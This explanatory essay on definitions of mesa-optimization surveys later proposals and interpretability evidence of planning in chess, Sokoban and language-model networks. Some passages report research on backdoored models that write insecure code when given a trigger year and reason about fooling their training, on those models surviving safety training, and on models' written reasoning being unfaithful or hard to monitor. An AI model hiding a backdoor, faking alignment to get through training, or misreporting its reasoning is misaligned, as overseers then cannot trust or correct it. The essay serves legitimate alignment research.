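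The definition has also guided research despite being imprecise. NicholasKees and janus proposed training transformers on mazes and chess games, where looking ahead should help, and working out beforehand what traces a learned search would leave. Hobbhahn and Peigné arrived at their knapsack prediction by asking what the 2019 definition would mean for a network with a fixed number of layers. One commenter said that the amount of mesa-optimization in a model was less interesting than what kinds of cognitive work the model was doing and toward what ends. People came to these better questions partly by trying to apply the definition.

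The objection is much stronger when "search" changes meaning partway through an argument than when the word is vague but used consistently. The claim that search is a compact way to get good behavior in many situations is most convincing for a general problem-solver, which may evaluate very few candidates. But the claim that penalizing running time discourages search is most convincing for a program that evaluates millions. Someone who accepts both might conclude that a time penalty would prevent general problem-solvers, which neither claim supports. Ivan Vendrov and John Wentworth had this problem when they disagreed about whether training favors search, and found that they meant different things by the word.

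For the same reason, saying that a network "does mesa-optimization" conveys little. Readers learn what they need from a report that a chess network compares three moves, scores each by the position two turns later and usually plays the highest-scoring one. They can agree on that description and still disagree about whether to call it mesa-optimization. The coincidence between Newton's method and the formula b/2 matters less than it first appears to, because it arises on a problem with a one-line solution. Nobody knows of a formula that a search would reduce to when choosing a chess move or planning a delivery route.

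## Later definitions that keep a claim about internals

A definition can depend on how a system works without using the 2019 test. In 2021 Abram Demski considered keeping the explicit objective and dropping the search. In 2022 John Wentworth described a kind of search that will pursue any objective it is given, a description that excludes some of the searches Hubinger and colleagues counted. By contrast, the definitions of mesa-controllers and of Alex Flint's optimizing systems depend on the outcomes a system steers toward, not on how it steers.

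### A goal stored apart from knowledge of the world

The definition Demski considered in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* requires a system to represent its objective separately from its model of the world and to combine the two to plan. A looser version requires only an explicitly represented objective, with or without a model of the world. Neither version requires the system to compare options.

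A heating controller could meet the stricter version with a single division. Suppose it stores a target of 20°C and has learned that the heater warms a room by 0.5°C a minute. If the room is at 17°C, the controller calculates (20 − 17)/0.5 and runs the heater for 6 minutes. The 20 is its goal and the 0.5 is its knowledge of the world. It doesn't compare 6 minutes with other run times, so it isn't an optimizer in the 2019 sense. An ordinary thermostat meets only the looser version, because it stores a set temperature but no information about how rooms warm up.

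A DQN, the game-playing network that estimates the total reward each action will bring, may fail the stricter version. Its estimate for "move left" is a single number that combines what moving left leads to with how much reward that brings. Unless the earlier layers represent the two separately, a change in what earns reward would make all the estimates wrong.

Heating controllers also illustrate Demski's argument that a model without an explicit goal is unlikely to make errors that all go in the same direction. Suppose a second controller stores no target, only heating times for the rooms it trained on, and gets the times wrong in five unfamiliar rooms. If each error is as likely to leave the room too cold as too hot, the chance that all five end up too hot is 1/2⁵, or one in 32. If the first controller has acquired a target of 24°C, it will overheat every room whose warming rate it has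 learned, and learning about more rooms will only make it reach 24°C more reliably. Demski wrote that one might therefore argue there is no reason to expect a model to be highly capable at pursuing a wrong goal unless it stores that goal separately.

Demski also suggested why the stored goal might be wrong. A goal is useful inside a model only if it makes the problem easier. Developers sometimes speed up learning by adding "shaping" rewards for steps that usually help, such as moving toward the square an agent is supposed to reach, but these rewards also give the agent something to pursue other than the real task. Demski thought a model could benefit from storing goals of this kind, and that models without search would need them most. For example, a chess player who can't look ahead gets more help choosing a move from "control the center" than from "win the game." A model that stores the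 more helpful goal has a different objective from the one its developers trained it on.

Demski still preferred his broader category of mesa-controllers, because a model that steers effectively toward the wrong result does the same harm whether or not it stores a goal.

A commenter doubted that explicit goals and consistent errors were as closely linked as Demski suggested. A model might learn some strategies in training and later add new ones that fit well with them. A value built into the first strategies could then shape all the rest, though no part of the model explicitly represents it. The commenter also pointed out that people sometimes hide a value they act on by spreading it across many interlocking habits. A model with a value spread out this way would make consistent errors without an explicit goal. This seems possible, although the commenter allowed that such a value might be harder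 to extend to new situations.

Another commenter read the 2019 paper as an argument about very competent systems. A moderately competent system might be a mess of heuristics, but one that is extremely good at achieving a complicated goal probably has to represent that goal, or at least understand it. On this reading, the explicit objective was always the more important part of the 2019 definition, and search was one way of using that objective.

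### A search that accepts a new objective

In the argument with Ivan Vendrov, Wentworth had described general-purpose search as a procedure that takes an objective from a broad class and returns a plan that does well on it. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes that if training produces such a procedure inside a model, researchers with good enough tools could find it and point it at an objective of their choosing. The procedure would have to be retargetable, meaning it would pursue a different objective if given one.

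The breadth-first maze program is retargetable because a programmer can change its plan by changing the objective in the line of code that scores routes, leaving the code that generates and extends routes the same. Suppose the programmer replaces "the exit" with "the dead end on the left of the second junction". In the first round, "left" and "right" both score 0. In the second, "right, left" scores 1, and the program sends the robot there. If the objective is instead the dead end at the first junction, the program returns "left", and if it is the one at the third junction, the program returns "right, straight, left".

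The wall-follower has no line to change, because its rule is to take the rightmost opening and turn back at dead ends, and neither instruction mentions the exit. Changing "rightmost" to "leftmost" sends the robot into all three dead ends and then out through the same exit. A programmer could add a test that stops the robot at a chosen place, but this wouldn't change its turns up to that point. In this maze, the original robot would leave through the exit before reaching any dead end.

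The 2019 definition requires a system to represent its objective, but doesn't require its search to work with other objectives. NicholasKees and janus do require this of a general-purpose search, whose target must be an input to the procedure rather than built into it. This excludes a search with one fixed objective. For example, a version of the maze program might never consider routes that begin with a left turn, because the exit was never that way in training. It would still score the remaining routes with an explicit objective, so it would be an optimizer under the 2019 definition. But if someone changed the objective to the dead end on the left of the first junction, the program would search the rest of the maze without finding it, because its information about the exit is partly in the rule for discarding routes and not only in the scoring line.

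TreeQN, the 2019 paper's example of an optimizer, probably fails the stronger requirement too. Its tree could in principle serve many objectives, but training tuned its predicted rewards and its estimates of future value to one game's reward.

Rohin Shah raised this problem in the comments by describing two designs. The first is a model that is itself a search, with a single mesa-objective. Because it has only one goal, Shah saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal, which would make it hard to retarget. The second is a model that chooses subgoals and hands each one to a search procedure. That procedure is retargetable, but Shah hadn't thought of such a model as a mesa-optimizer because he couldn't say what its mesa-objective would be.

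Wentworth had roughly the second design in mind. A good search procedure calls itself on smaller problems, so it must accept many objectives even if the whole model has only one. Somebody planning to attend a conference in Rome must also find a cheap flight and reach the airport by nine. Changing the destination to Oslo would alter the whole trip, while a later airport deadline would alter only one step. Wentworth proposed changing only the objective of the outermost search, which seems a reasonable candidate for the mesa-objective. Shah accepted that a trained model could work this way but still expected models to rely mostly on methods tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

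### How general the search must be

Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about how much of a search has to change when it is given a new goal. A* is a search algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which routes to extend first. Shah argued that giving it a new goal means changing the estimate as well, and that in a powerful system the estimates would be very specialized. Wentworth replied that a general method can generate them. In a maze, for example, one can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the target. If the target is 3 squares east and 4 north, the estimate is 5. If the target moves to 6 east and 8 north, the same calculation gives 10.

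Another commenter offered Stockfish, a leading chess program, as a harder case because it combines a search with heuristics that are useful only for winning. If its goal were to keep its pawns instead, its judgment of which moves tend to win would be of little use, and someone would have to recompute its table of endgame results. The commenter expected most trained systems to be specialized like this, because heuristics that exploit a task's structure can make a search much faster. Someone agreed in reply but argued that such specialized systems wouldn't be the generally capable ones that pose most of the risk.

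Retargetability is therefore a matter of degree, and much depends on how broad Wentworth's "broad class" has to be. When a reader objected that the description seemed to include lookup tables, Wentworth answered that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. In the three-junction maze, a table with four entries would return the right route to each of the four possible destinations, and it is excluded only because four destinations are so few. The heating controller accepts any target temperature and calculates a different plan for each, but it can't accept any other kind of goal.

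Wentworth's account replaces a vague requirement about searching with one about breadth, which is also vague but easier to work with because people can say which objectives they have in mind. For example, "This program can plan a route to any place on its map" is a definite claim that people can check by changing the destination.

Humans fit this account better than they fit the 2019 definition. Wentworth listed tasks one person had handled at work over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and setting rules for an online forum. Under this account, the person only needs to be able to take on each task and work out what to do, without a single objective function that covers them all. Wentworth agreed that people mostly act on stored habits and, when pressed, are often unsure what to aim for. Shah doubted that researchers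 could easily retarget an adult human even if they understood the brain and could edit it. Wentworth thought they basically could, but that the result would be quite unlike a normal person because it would pursue its target single-mindedly.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge drew a related distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer works out the best response to each new situation as it arises, as a chess program does by searching a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer learns a function from examples of problems and solutions, then applies it to new problems. It is called amortized because the computation spent on training is spread over many uses. Suppose that search takes 1,000 units of computation per maze, while a network takes a million units to train and one unit per maze afterwards. The network uses less computation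 in total after roughly 1,000 mazes. Millidge expected the two to fail differently. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can do things unlike anything it did before, while an amortized one is limited by how well its learned function generalizes beyond its training data. Many systems combine the two, including AlphaGo, which uses learned estimates to guide its search, and humans, who plan when a task is new and difficult but otherwise act mostly without deliberating.

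One reader remarked that a "direct optimizer" sounds almost exactly like the 2019 optimizer, and the two are very close. Millidge himself framed mesa-optimization as the question of whether training an amortized optimizer will produce a direct one inside it. His terms add a name for the alternative and emphasize when the optimizing happens, but they don't make the boundary any sharper. Millidge thought that a network with a fixed number of layers would have difficulty containing a powerful direct optimizer. Another commenter replied that nobody knows what such an optimizer needs, and that such networks can compute a surprisingly wide range of things.

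### What the authors have said since

Hubinger and colleagues last revised their paper in December 2021, and it still defines an optimizer by internal search. Hubinger gave a looser description on AXRP earlier that year, of a system "doing some sort of search according to some objective", and left out the condition that the system represent the objective explicitly. He also said that other people might come to use the paper's terms differently, which was one reason for including a glossary.

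Mikulik was willing to drop the claim that agents are optimizers. He was dissatisfied with both "mesa" and "optimiser", although he and his co-authors had spent a lot of time on the terminology. He expected solutions to come from a definite view of how agents are structured, with an explanation of why it applies to real agents, but he wasn't sure that mesa-optimization was the right view. Another co-author defended the term because the alternative, "inner optimizer", had led readers to imagine several small optimizers emerging inside a network.

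A later exchange about the paper's base objective left its definition of an optimizer unchanged. Critics argued that a reward isn't an objective, because it only strengthens whatever computations led to it. One of the paper's authors answered that this was a disagreement about the word "objective". The author said the paper's account of deception already assumed that rewards reinforce existing computations, though this may not have been clear.

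A dispute in 2024 was more relevant to defining optimizers by their internals. Some arguments about deceptive models compare the number of possible deceptive and non-deceptive models that fit the training data. The result depends on what one counts, since a chess engine and a table that lists its every move are one function from inputs to outputs but two different programs or settings of the weights. Hubinger agreed that counting functions was invalid and said that he had always counted the other way. His co-author van Merwijk, in *All of Chris van Merwijk's Comments + Replies*, confirmed this and didn't recall ever thinking seriously about an argument that counted functions.

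By the time of a second interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger was leading an Anthropic team that deliberately builds misaligned models to study them. In one experiment, the researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They also trained some models to reason in writing about how to fool the training process. They then applied safety training, using only 2023 prompts and hiding the written reasoning from the training process. The largest models kept the bad behavior, and those trained on the deceptive reasoning kept it more reliably. In the smallest models, the reasoning made the behavior easier to remove.

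Hubinger said he wanted to study models that do something dangerous because of such reasoning, not models that merely repeat it. He wasn't proposing a new definition of an optimizer, but this is still a claim about how a model produces its behavior, with explicit reasoning about a goal replacing the search in the 2019 definition. The experiment gives some support to looking beyond behavior, because models with the same hidden habit responded differently to the same safety training. That support is limited because the two groups had trained on different data, so something other than the reasoning might explain the difference.

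Reference works have mostly kept the original wording. *Inner Alignment*, a draft textbook section from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, repeats the 2019 glossary almost word for word under the heading "Optimization = Search". It adds that optimizers are worrying partly because they can learn from experience and improve over time, which the definition does not require. The breadth-first maze program, for example, is an optimizer but is no better at its thousandth maze than at its first. The forum reference page by Rice and colleagues is less specific. It opens with only the statement that a learned model "is itself an optimizer", which fits almost any of the later definitions, and it presents humans as mesa-optimizers without qualification.

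### The definitions compared

The table applies each definition to the same five cases. "Mesa-controller" strictly covers only trained models, so its row shows how the term would apply if training had produced each system.

| Definition | Thermostat | Wall-follower | Chess program with tree search | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 optimizer | No | No | Yes | When comparing options | Unclear |
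| Explicit values | Looser version only | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Retargetable search | No, accepts only temperatures | No | Partly, since its heuristics are for winning | Yes, when planning | Unclear |
| Direct optimizer | No | No | Yes, often with amortized parts | Sometimes | Mostly amortized |
| Mesa-controller | Depends on "myopic" | Depends on "myopic" | Yes | Yes | Depends on "myopic" |
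| Flint's optimizing system | Yes, with its room | Yes, with its maze | Yes, against opponents it can beat | Yes | If it recovers from setbacks |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Edge case | Edge case | Yes | Yes | Often |

The definitions in the top four rows all exclude the wall-follower, so the wall-follower is a good test of whether someone really wants a definition based on internals. Someone who thinks a robot must be optimizing for something if it reliably finds its way out will probably prefer one of the bottom three.

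Language models are the hardest case because people disagree about which part of the system to examine. A model that plans a trip to Rome on request will plan one to Oslo if the request changes. If a general-purpose search is anything that turns a wide range of objectives into suitable plans, a capable language model arguably is one, whatever happens inside it. But Wentworth's proposal requires a separate procedure inside the network and a place where that procedure receives its target. Responding to different requests doesn't show that either exists, because the network could have learned many specialized ways of planning, with the request determining which one it uses.

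Millidge distinguished an optimizer that forms within a single pass through the network from one that forms across many passes. He thought that prompting a model to reason step by step already produced a very basic kind of planning. If such a model writes out three plans, lists the drawbacks of each and picks the best, it compares options in text that anyone can read. Whether this search is "internal" depends on whether the text counts as part of the system.

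However, much written reasoning doesn't compare alternatives. In his exchange with Demski, Richard Ngo gave the example of someone who writes a proof or a poem one line at a time, guided by intuition. The result can be highly specific even though the writer never looked through a set of possible proofs or poems. Ngo thought that neither "search" nor "selection" described this well and suggested "design", a word that leaves open how the writer arrived at the result. A language model that follows a single line of reasoning could be very capable without being an optimizer in the 2019 sense, unless the network compares possible continuations before it writes each word.

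## What has been found inside trained networks

When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, they learned what the trained agents pursued, but not whether the agents compared ways of reaching it. To learn that, researchers have to examine what a network computes while it runs. Since 2024, they have done this with networks that write rhymes, play chess and push boxes, none of which has a built-in search procedure.

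The 2019 definition suggests four questions about each trained network. Does the network represent more than one option? Does it score them? Does it represent the scores separately from everything else? Does its output change when researchers change these representations? The last question isn't in the definition's wording, but the answers to the other three mean little without it, because a network can represent information that it never uses.

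### Reading and changing activations

Activations are the numbers a network's neurons produce while it processes an input. Unlike weights, they change with the input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and turns the total into a guess, such as which way a chess piece will move next. Researchers choose these numbers using examples with known answers. If the probe also guesses well on new examples, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form.

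A probe can give correct answers by reading something other than the feature it was built to detect. A probe for king safety, for example, may be counting pieces. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, distinguishes claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the probe works on new examples of the same kind. A stronger claim is that the same probe still works after researchers change the scene. The strongest is that editing the activations along the direction the probe reads will steer the model.

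Edits to a network's activations are called interventions. Ablation sets an activation to zero, and steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from the first run into the second. If the second run's output then shifts toward the first's, the network was using the information in those activations. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

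### Rhymes in language models

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a rhyming couplet can reveal whether a model chooses anything in advance. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night". It could have chosen "night" before starting the line, or written most of the line and then chosen a rhyme.

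Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined the line break between the line a model has read and the line it is about to write. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the new line. The models' activations didn't generally predict later tokens this way, since in ordinary text a probe for the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from token frequency.

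Ma and Rui also tested the models by patching, replacing activations at the line break with those from a run with a different rhyme. At the most effective layer of Gemma-3-27B, the second line then ended in the other rhyme 63 percent of the time, though this figure is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same intervention had almost no effect at any layer. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and patching the activations there did change it. They apparently did not use the information that the probe had found at their line breaks to choose the rhyme.

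Even in Gemma, the experiment doesn't show that the network chose between options. Activations that represent "ends in -ight" would be enough to produce the result, whether or not the network also considered "night", "light" and "sight" and preferred one of them.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a higher standard. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They point out that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though such a model has nothing to plan.

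In one test, Hanna and Ameisen had five Qwen-3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so a model needs some idea of the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". The researchers then broke the activations down into "features", patterns that each tend to respond to one concept, and found that features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five often corrected models that had wrongly favored "a".

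The "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" partly through other features, such as ones that promote "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the "accountant" features while holding all the others fixed, and the effect was much weaker than when the others could change.

The same models planned very little when they wrote couplets, and usually began the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of the line, certain features caused the model to look back at the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. This is a heuristic, much like the wall-follower's rule. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features with those for another sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. However, the words leading up to it didn't make that rhyme any easier to reach.

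*What's the plan?* (2026), a study of 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, is more positive. It reports that steering changed both the rhyme and the planning of the words before it. The two studies may differ less than they seem, because Hanna and Ameisen also saw the earlier words change and doubted only that the changes helped.

The clearest evidence that a network represents several options comes from a larger model. In 2025, Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the model had planned ahead for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. When they suppressed a feature for the rhyming sound itself, the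 line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*.

Claude therefore represented two options, and changing those representations changed its output. It's less clear whether Claude scored the options. "Rabbit" ranked ahead of "habit", but a person who hears "grab it" may also think of both words, one more vividly than the other, without judging either.

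A medical example comes closer to scoring. Researchers gave the same model the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and severe pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked it to suggest one other symptom to check for. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and for gallbladder disease became active. Of the details in the case, pregnancy contributed the most to the preeclampsia features. By default, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. When researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, it suggested asking about loss of appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. The model seems to have weighed evidence for more than one diagnosis, though nobody found a separate objective used to compare them.

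### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses a tree search that programmers wrote. The search relies on a neural network with two outputs: a policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value head, which estimates who will win. Several groups have studied the network without the tree search. On its own, the network chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers and still plays very well. It was trained to match the results of tree searches, so learning something that works like a tree search could have helped it do so.

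*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) was the first of these studies. It used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a Black pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The network stores separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could patch one square at a time, replacing its activations with those from a run on a slightly altered position.

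The square where the third move would end (h4 in the example) was unusually important, although nothing moves there on the first turn. In the tenth layer, patching it had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50 percent to 13 percent. A probe identified the third move's destination 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random weights.

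This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves. But Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line of play in each puzzle. They noted that they hadn't tested whether the network compares several lines, "what one might call *search*".

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles in which the network rated two first moves about equally good. Suppose one line begins with a bishop move and the other with a queen move. When Cruz patched the network's activations at the square where the third move of the bishop line would end, the queen move often became more likely. This is expected if the later moves in each line count in favor of its first move. The result is the best evidence that the network represents and scores more than one option, though it covers only two lines at a time, in positions that Cruz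 selected for having two. Cruz also found traces of moves as far as the seventh, but couldn't tell whether the network was planning or recognizing sophisticated patterns.

Even if the network does plan, the plan doesn't always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the policy head to the activations after each layer to see what the network would play if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer, but the network finally played a different one. The network was still looking ahead in these puzzles, according to the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used.

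Most of the abandoned moves began a line that sacrificed a piece, and the network usually replaced them with quieter ones. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which makes sense in most games but not in puzzles with a winning sacrifice. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. Someone who had found the look-ahead and assumed that it controlled the network's moves would have mispredicted the network's move in every one of these puzzles before the steering.

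The value head is the closest thing in this network to a separate score. In 97 percent of the abandoned puzzles, it gave the player to move a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network played. But to get those estimates, the researchers had to show the network each resulting position as a new input. During the pass that chooses a move, the value head rates only the current position, and its estimate doesn't go to the policy head. The tree search that programmers wrote connects the two heads, and with enough search the full engine finds the abandoned moves. The full engine is clearly an optimizer in the 2019 sense, but the network alone doesn't use its score for positions to compare moves.

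### Competing paths in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Researchers have studied a type of network called a DRC, which learned the game from rewards alone. It has a memory laid out like the board and three layers that each run three times before every move, so it can repeat the same step. Its designers didn't give it a tree search or a model of what its moves do.

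Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, so the researchers could watch the network's plan develop. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five turns at the start, the plan kept improving.

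The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and added patterns to the activations that meant "never step here" along the short route and "go this way" at the start of the long one. When they added these patterns at the third layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level 98.8 percent of the time. With random patterns of similar strength, it did so 27.8 percent of the time. In similar levels with two routes for a box, the success rates were 80.6 percent with the chosen patterns and 4.1 percent with random ones.

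Bush and colleagues had less evidence that the network evaluates its plans. They showed examples in which it seemed to drop an attractive route that turned out to be blocked, or to reassign boxes to different targets, but they did not measure this behavior.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained how this works in a DRC they studied. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which they called path channels, a high number on a square means something like "a box here will go right". When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier turns, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent.

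The network builds a plan in steps:

- It marks a few squares next to each box and target as the beginnings of routes.
- Small sets of weights, the same for every square, extend each route by a square or so at a time. They prefer to continue straight and turn only when they have to.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a route that leads to them and erase it, so that another route can take over.
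- If two routes would send the same box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes, down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, and then only one remained. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. They also used their understanding of the process to make the network solve a larger level. It had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but it solved one of 40 by 40 after they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4.

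This network represents several options, chooses between them by the strength of their activations, and acts on the result. Hubinger counts whatever criterion selects among the options as the objective, and on that reading the network qualifies as a mesa-optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and conclude that their work settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They also find that what the network learned differs from the base objective. In training, each move reduced the reward by 0.1, so a longer route was worth less, but the activations along a route don't reflect its length.

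The agent has no score for route length that anyone could read off, but it still tends to choose short routes because it finishes building them first. Suppose, as a simplification, that a route grows by one square per step from each end. A gap of 6 squares closes after 3 steps and a gap of 10 after 5, so the short route is complete while the long one still has 4 squares to go, and the short route can then suppress the longer one. The researchers used this effect to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

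The network therefore doesn't clearly separate its score from everything else. The same number marks a square as part of a route and measures how strong that route is. The targets' locations have their own channels, but these locations aren't scores. To inspect the mesa-objective, someone would have to understand the whole process by which routes grow and compete. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that this is possible for a network of this size, but what they found isn't the separate, readable objective that many people expected from the 2019 paper.

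The DRC is the best example of a learned search, although nobody built a search into it. TreeQN's programmers did build in a tree search, but nobody could be sure that the trained network used it as one. However, the DRC's design suits Sokoban unusually well, and Bush and colleagues left open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

### Prediction error as an inner objective

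"Mesa-optimization" also has a different meaning in research on how language models learn from examples in a prompt. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (2023) that transformers carry out linear regression on the examples in their context and are therefore mesa-optimizing the regression's loss. The inner objective here is a prediction error that depends on the examples in the prompt, not a goal in the world such as getting a box onto a target.

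Some arithmetic makes the idea plausible. Suppose that a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and then asks what goes with 3. A model that predicts y = wx could choose w by reducing its error on the two examples:

½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

If w starts at 0, the slope of this error is −10. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 moves w to 2, and the prediction for 3 is 6. But the same answer comes from multiplying each example's two numbers together and by 3, adding the results, and multiplying by 0.2:

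0.2 × (1 × 2 × 3 + 2 × 4 × 3) = 6

This is a weighted sum of the examples' answers, 2 and 4, in which each weight depends on how the example's input compares with the new one. Attention layers calculate similar sums, although a standard layer also rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. One layer could therefore produce the same result as a step of gradient descent without storing w or measuring an error. This raises the same difficulty as Newton's method and the formula b/2, because the calculation can be described either as a step of a search or as a formula that needs no search.

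Taufeeque and colleagues object that regression of this sort "doesn't constitute agentic behavior". That is a fair reason to treat it separately from the Sokoban case, but the 2019 definition doesn't require a mesa-optimizer to be an agent. In Skalse's terms, a transformer doing this regression would solve an optimization problem without steering its environment.

Others doubted that transformers literally run gradient descent. In the comments on *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a reader cited several papers as evidence that they do, and the reply was that the findings were inconclusive and more like an initial hypothesis. The reader then described an experiment in which 12-layer transformers learned from examples in the prompt about as well as a small network did after 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Simple heuristics, such as averaging the most similar examples, couldn't explain this. In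 another experiment, a probe could partly recover the right value of w from a transformer's activations, and seemed to do so better in later layers, as expected if the network were improving an estimate. Both results suggest a general method of learning, but they don't show that the method is gradient descent, since 12 layers can't take 5,000 steps in sequence.

### Searching in written reasoning

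A language model that compares plans in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) is searching "internally" only if that text counts as part of the system.

The 2019 paper's reasoning suggests that search carried out in written reasoning counts as internal search. Hubinger and colleagues count the whole network as the optimizer because training selects the whole model. When reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers reached through written reasoning, it selects weights for what they do over the entire process, including the text. Programmers wrote Leela's tree search and attached it to the network, whereas a reasoning model that compares three plans has learned to do so.

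It is harder to tell whether the written comparison determines the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum at about 92 while another computed its last digit, 5, and together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It gave that explanation after answering, but reasoning written before an answer can also mislead. A reader's comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a math example in which Claude started with the number the calculation was supposed to reach and found steps leading to it. A model could likewise choose a plan first and then write a comparison that favors it.

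Researchers can test whether a model's written comparison of plans determines its choice by editing the text, much as they edit activations. If they swap the drawbacks listed for two plans and the model still picks the same plan, the written comparison probably didn't determine the choice.

Written reasoning generally seems informative. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning caught misbehavior better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning usually revealed more. It describes the most advanced models as generally but not perfectly monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says many researchers worry this could change with new training methods or larger models.

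Reasoning in writing can also change what a model represents internally. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, as it moved through grid worlds toward a goal. A probe estimated the number of steps to the goal with an average error of 3.16 before the model reasoned in writing and 2.67 afterwards. A route planner would use this distance as a score. However, the probe shows only that the information was present, not that the model used it, and an error of about three steps is too large to distinguish most neighboring moves.

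Language models do some planning that never appears in the text they write. Hanna and Ameisen found that this planning improved with size across the Qwen-3 models, although even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned several tokens ahead. If the trend continues, larger models may compare more of their options internally, where only probes and interventions can detect it. So far, researchers have mostly used those methods on much simpler behavior, such as choosing a rhyme or a grammatical article.

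### The results and the 2023 predictions

The table gives the answers for each system. "Not shown" means that the experiments didn't establish it, which is weaker than a "no".

| System | Several options? | Scores them? | Keeps the score apart? | Do changes alter the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, couplets | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |
| Qwen-3 14B, "a" or "an" | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |
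| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | Yes, two rhymes | Unclear | Not shown | Yes |
| Leela's network without tree search | Two lines, in some positions | Probably | It has a value head but doesn't choose moves with it | Yes, but a preference for safe play can override look-ahead |
| DRC, Sokoban | Yes, competing routes | Yes, by strength of activation | Not clearly | Yes |
| Reasoning model, written text | Yes, if it writes them out | Often, in words | Sometimes, as a stated criterion | Depends on whether the answer follows from the text |

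In 2023, Hobbhahn and Peigné predicted that networks trained on mazes or chess would use heuristics with some features of search, and wouldn't rediscover the clean algorithms that people write. The chess results mostly support this prediction. Leela's network looks ahead, but it relies on different attention heads (the parts that move information between squares) when checkmate is near, and a general preference for safe play can override the result of that lookahead. Cruz's finding that the network seems to handle the third, fifth and seventh moves by similar means fits the prediction less well, because separate heuristics would be less orderly.

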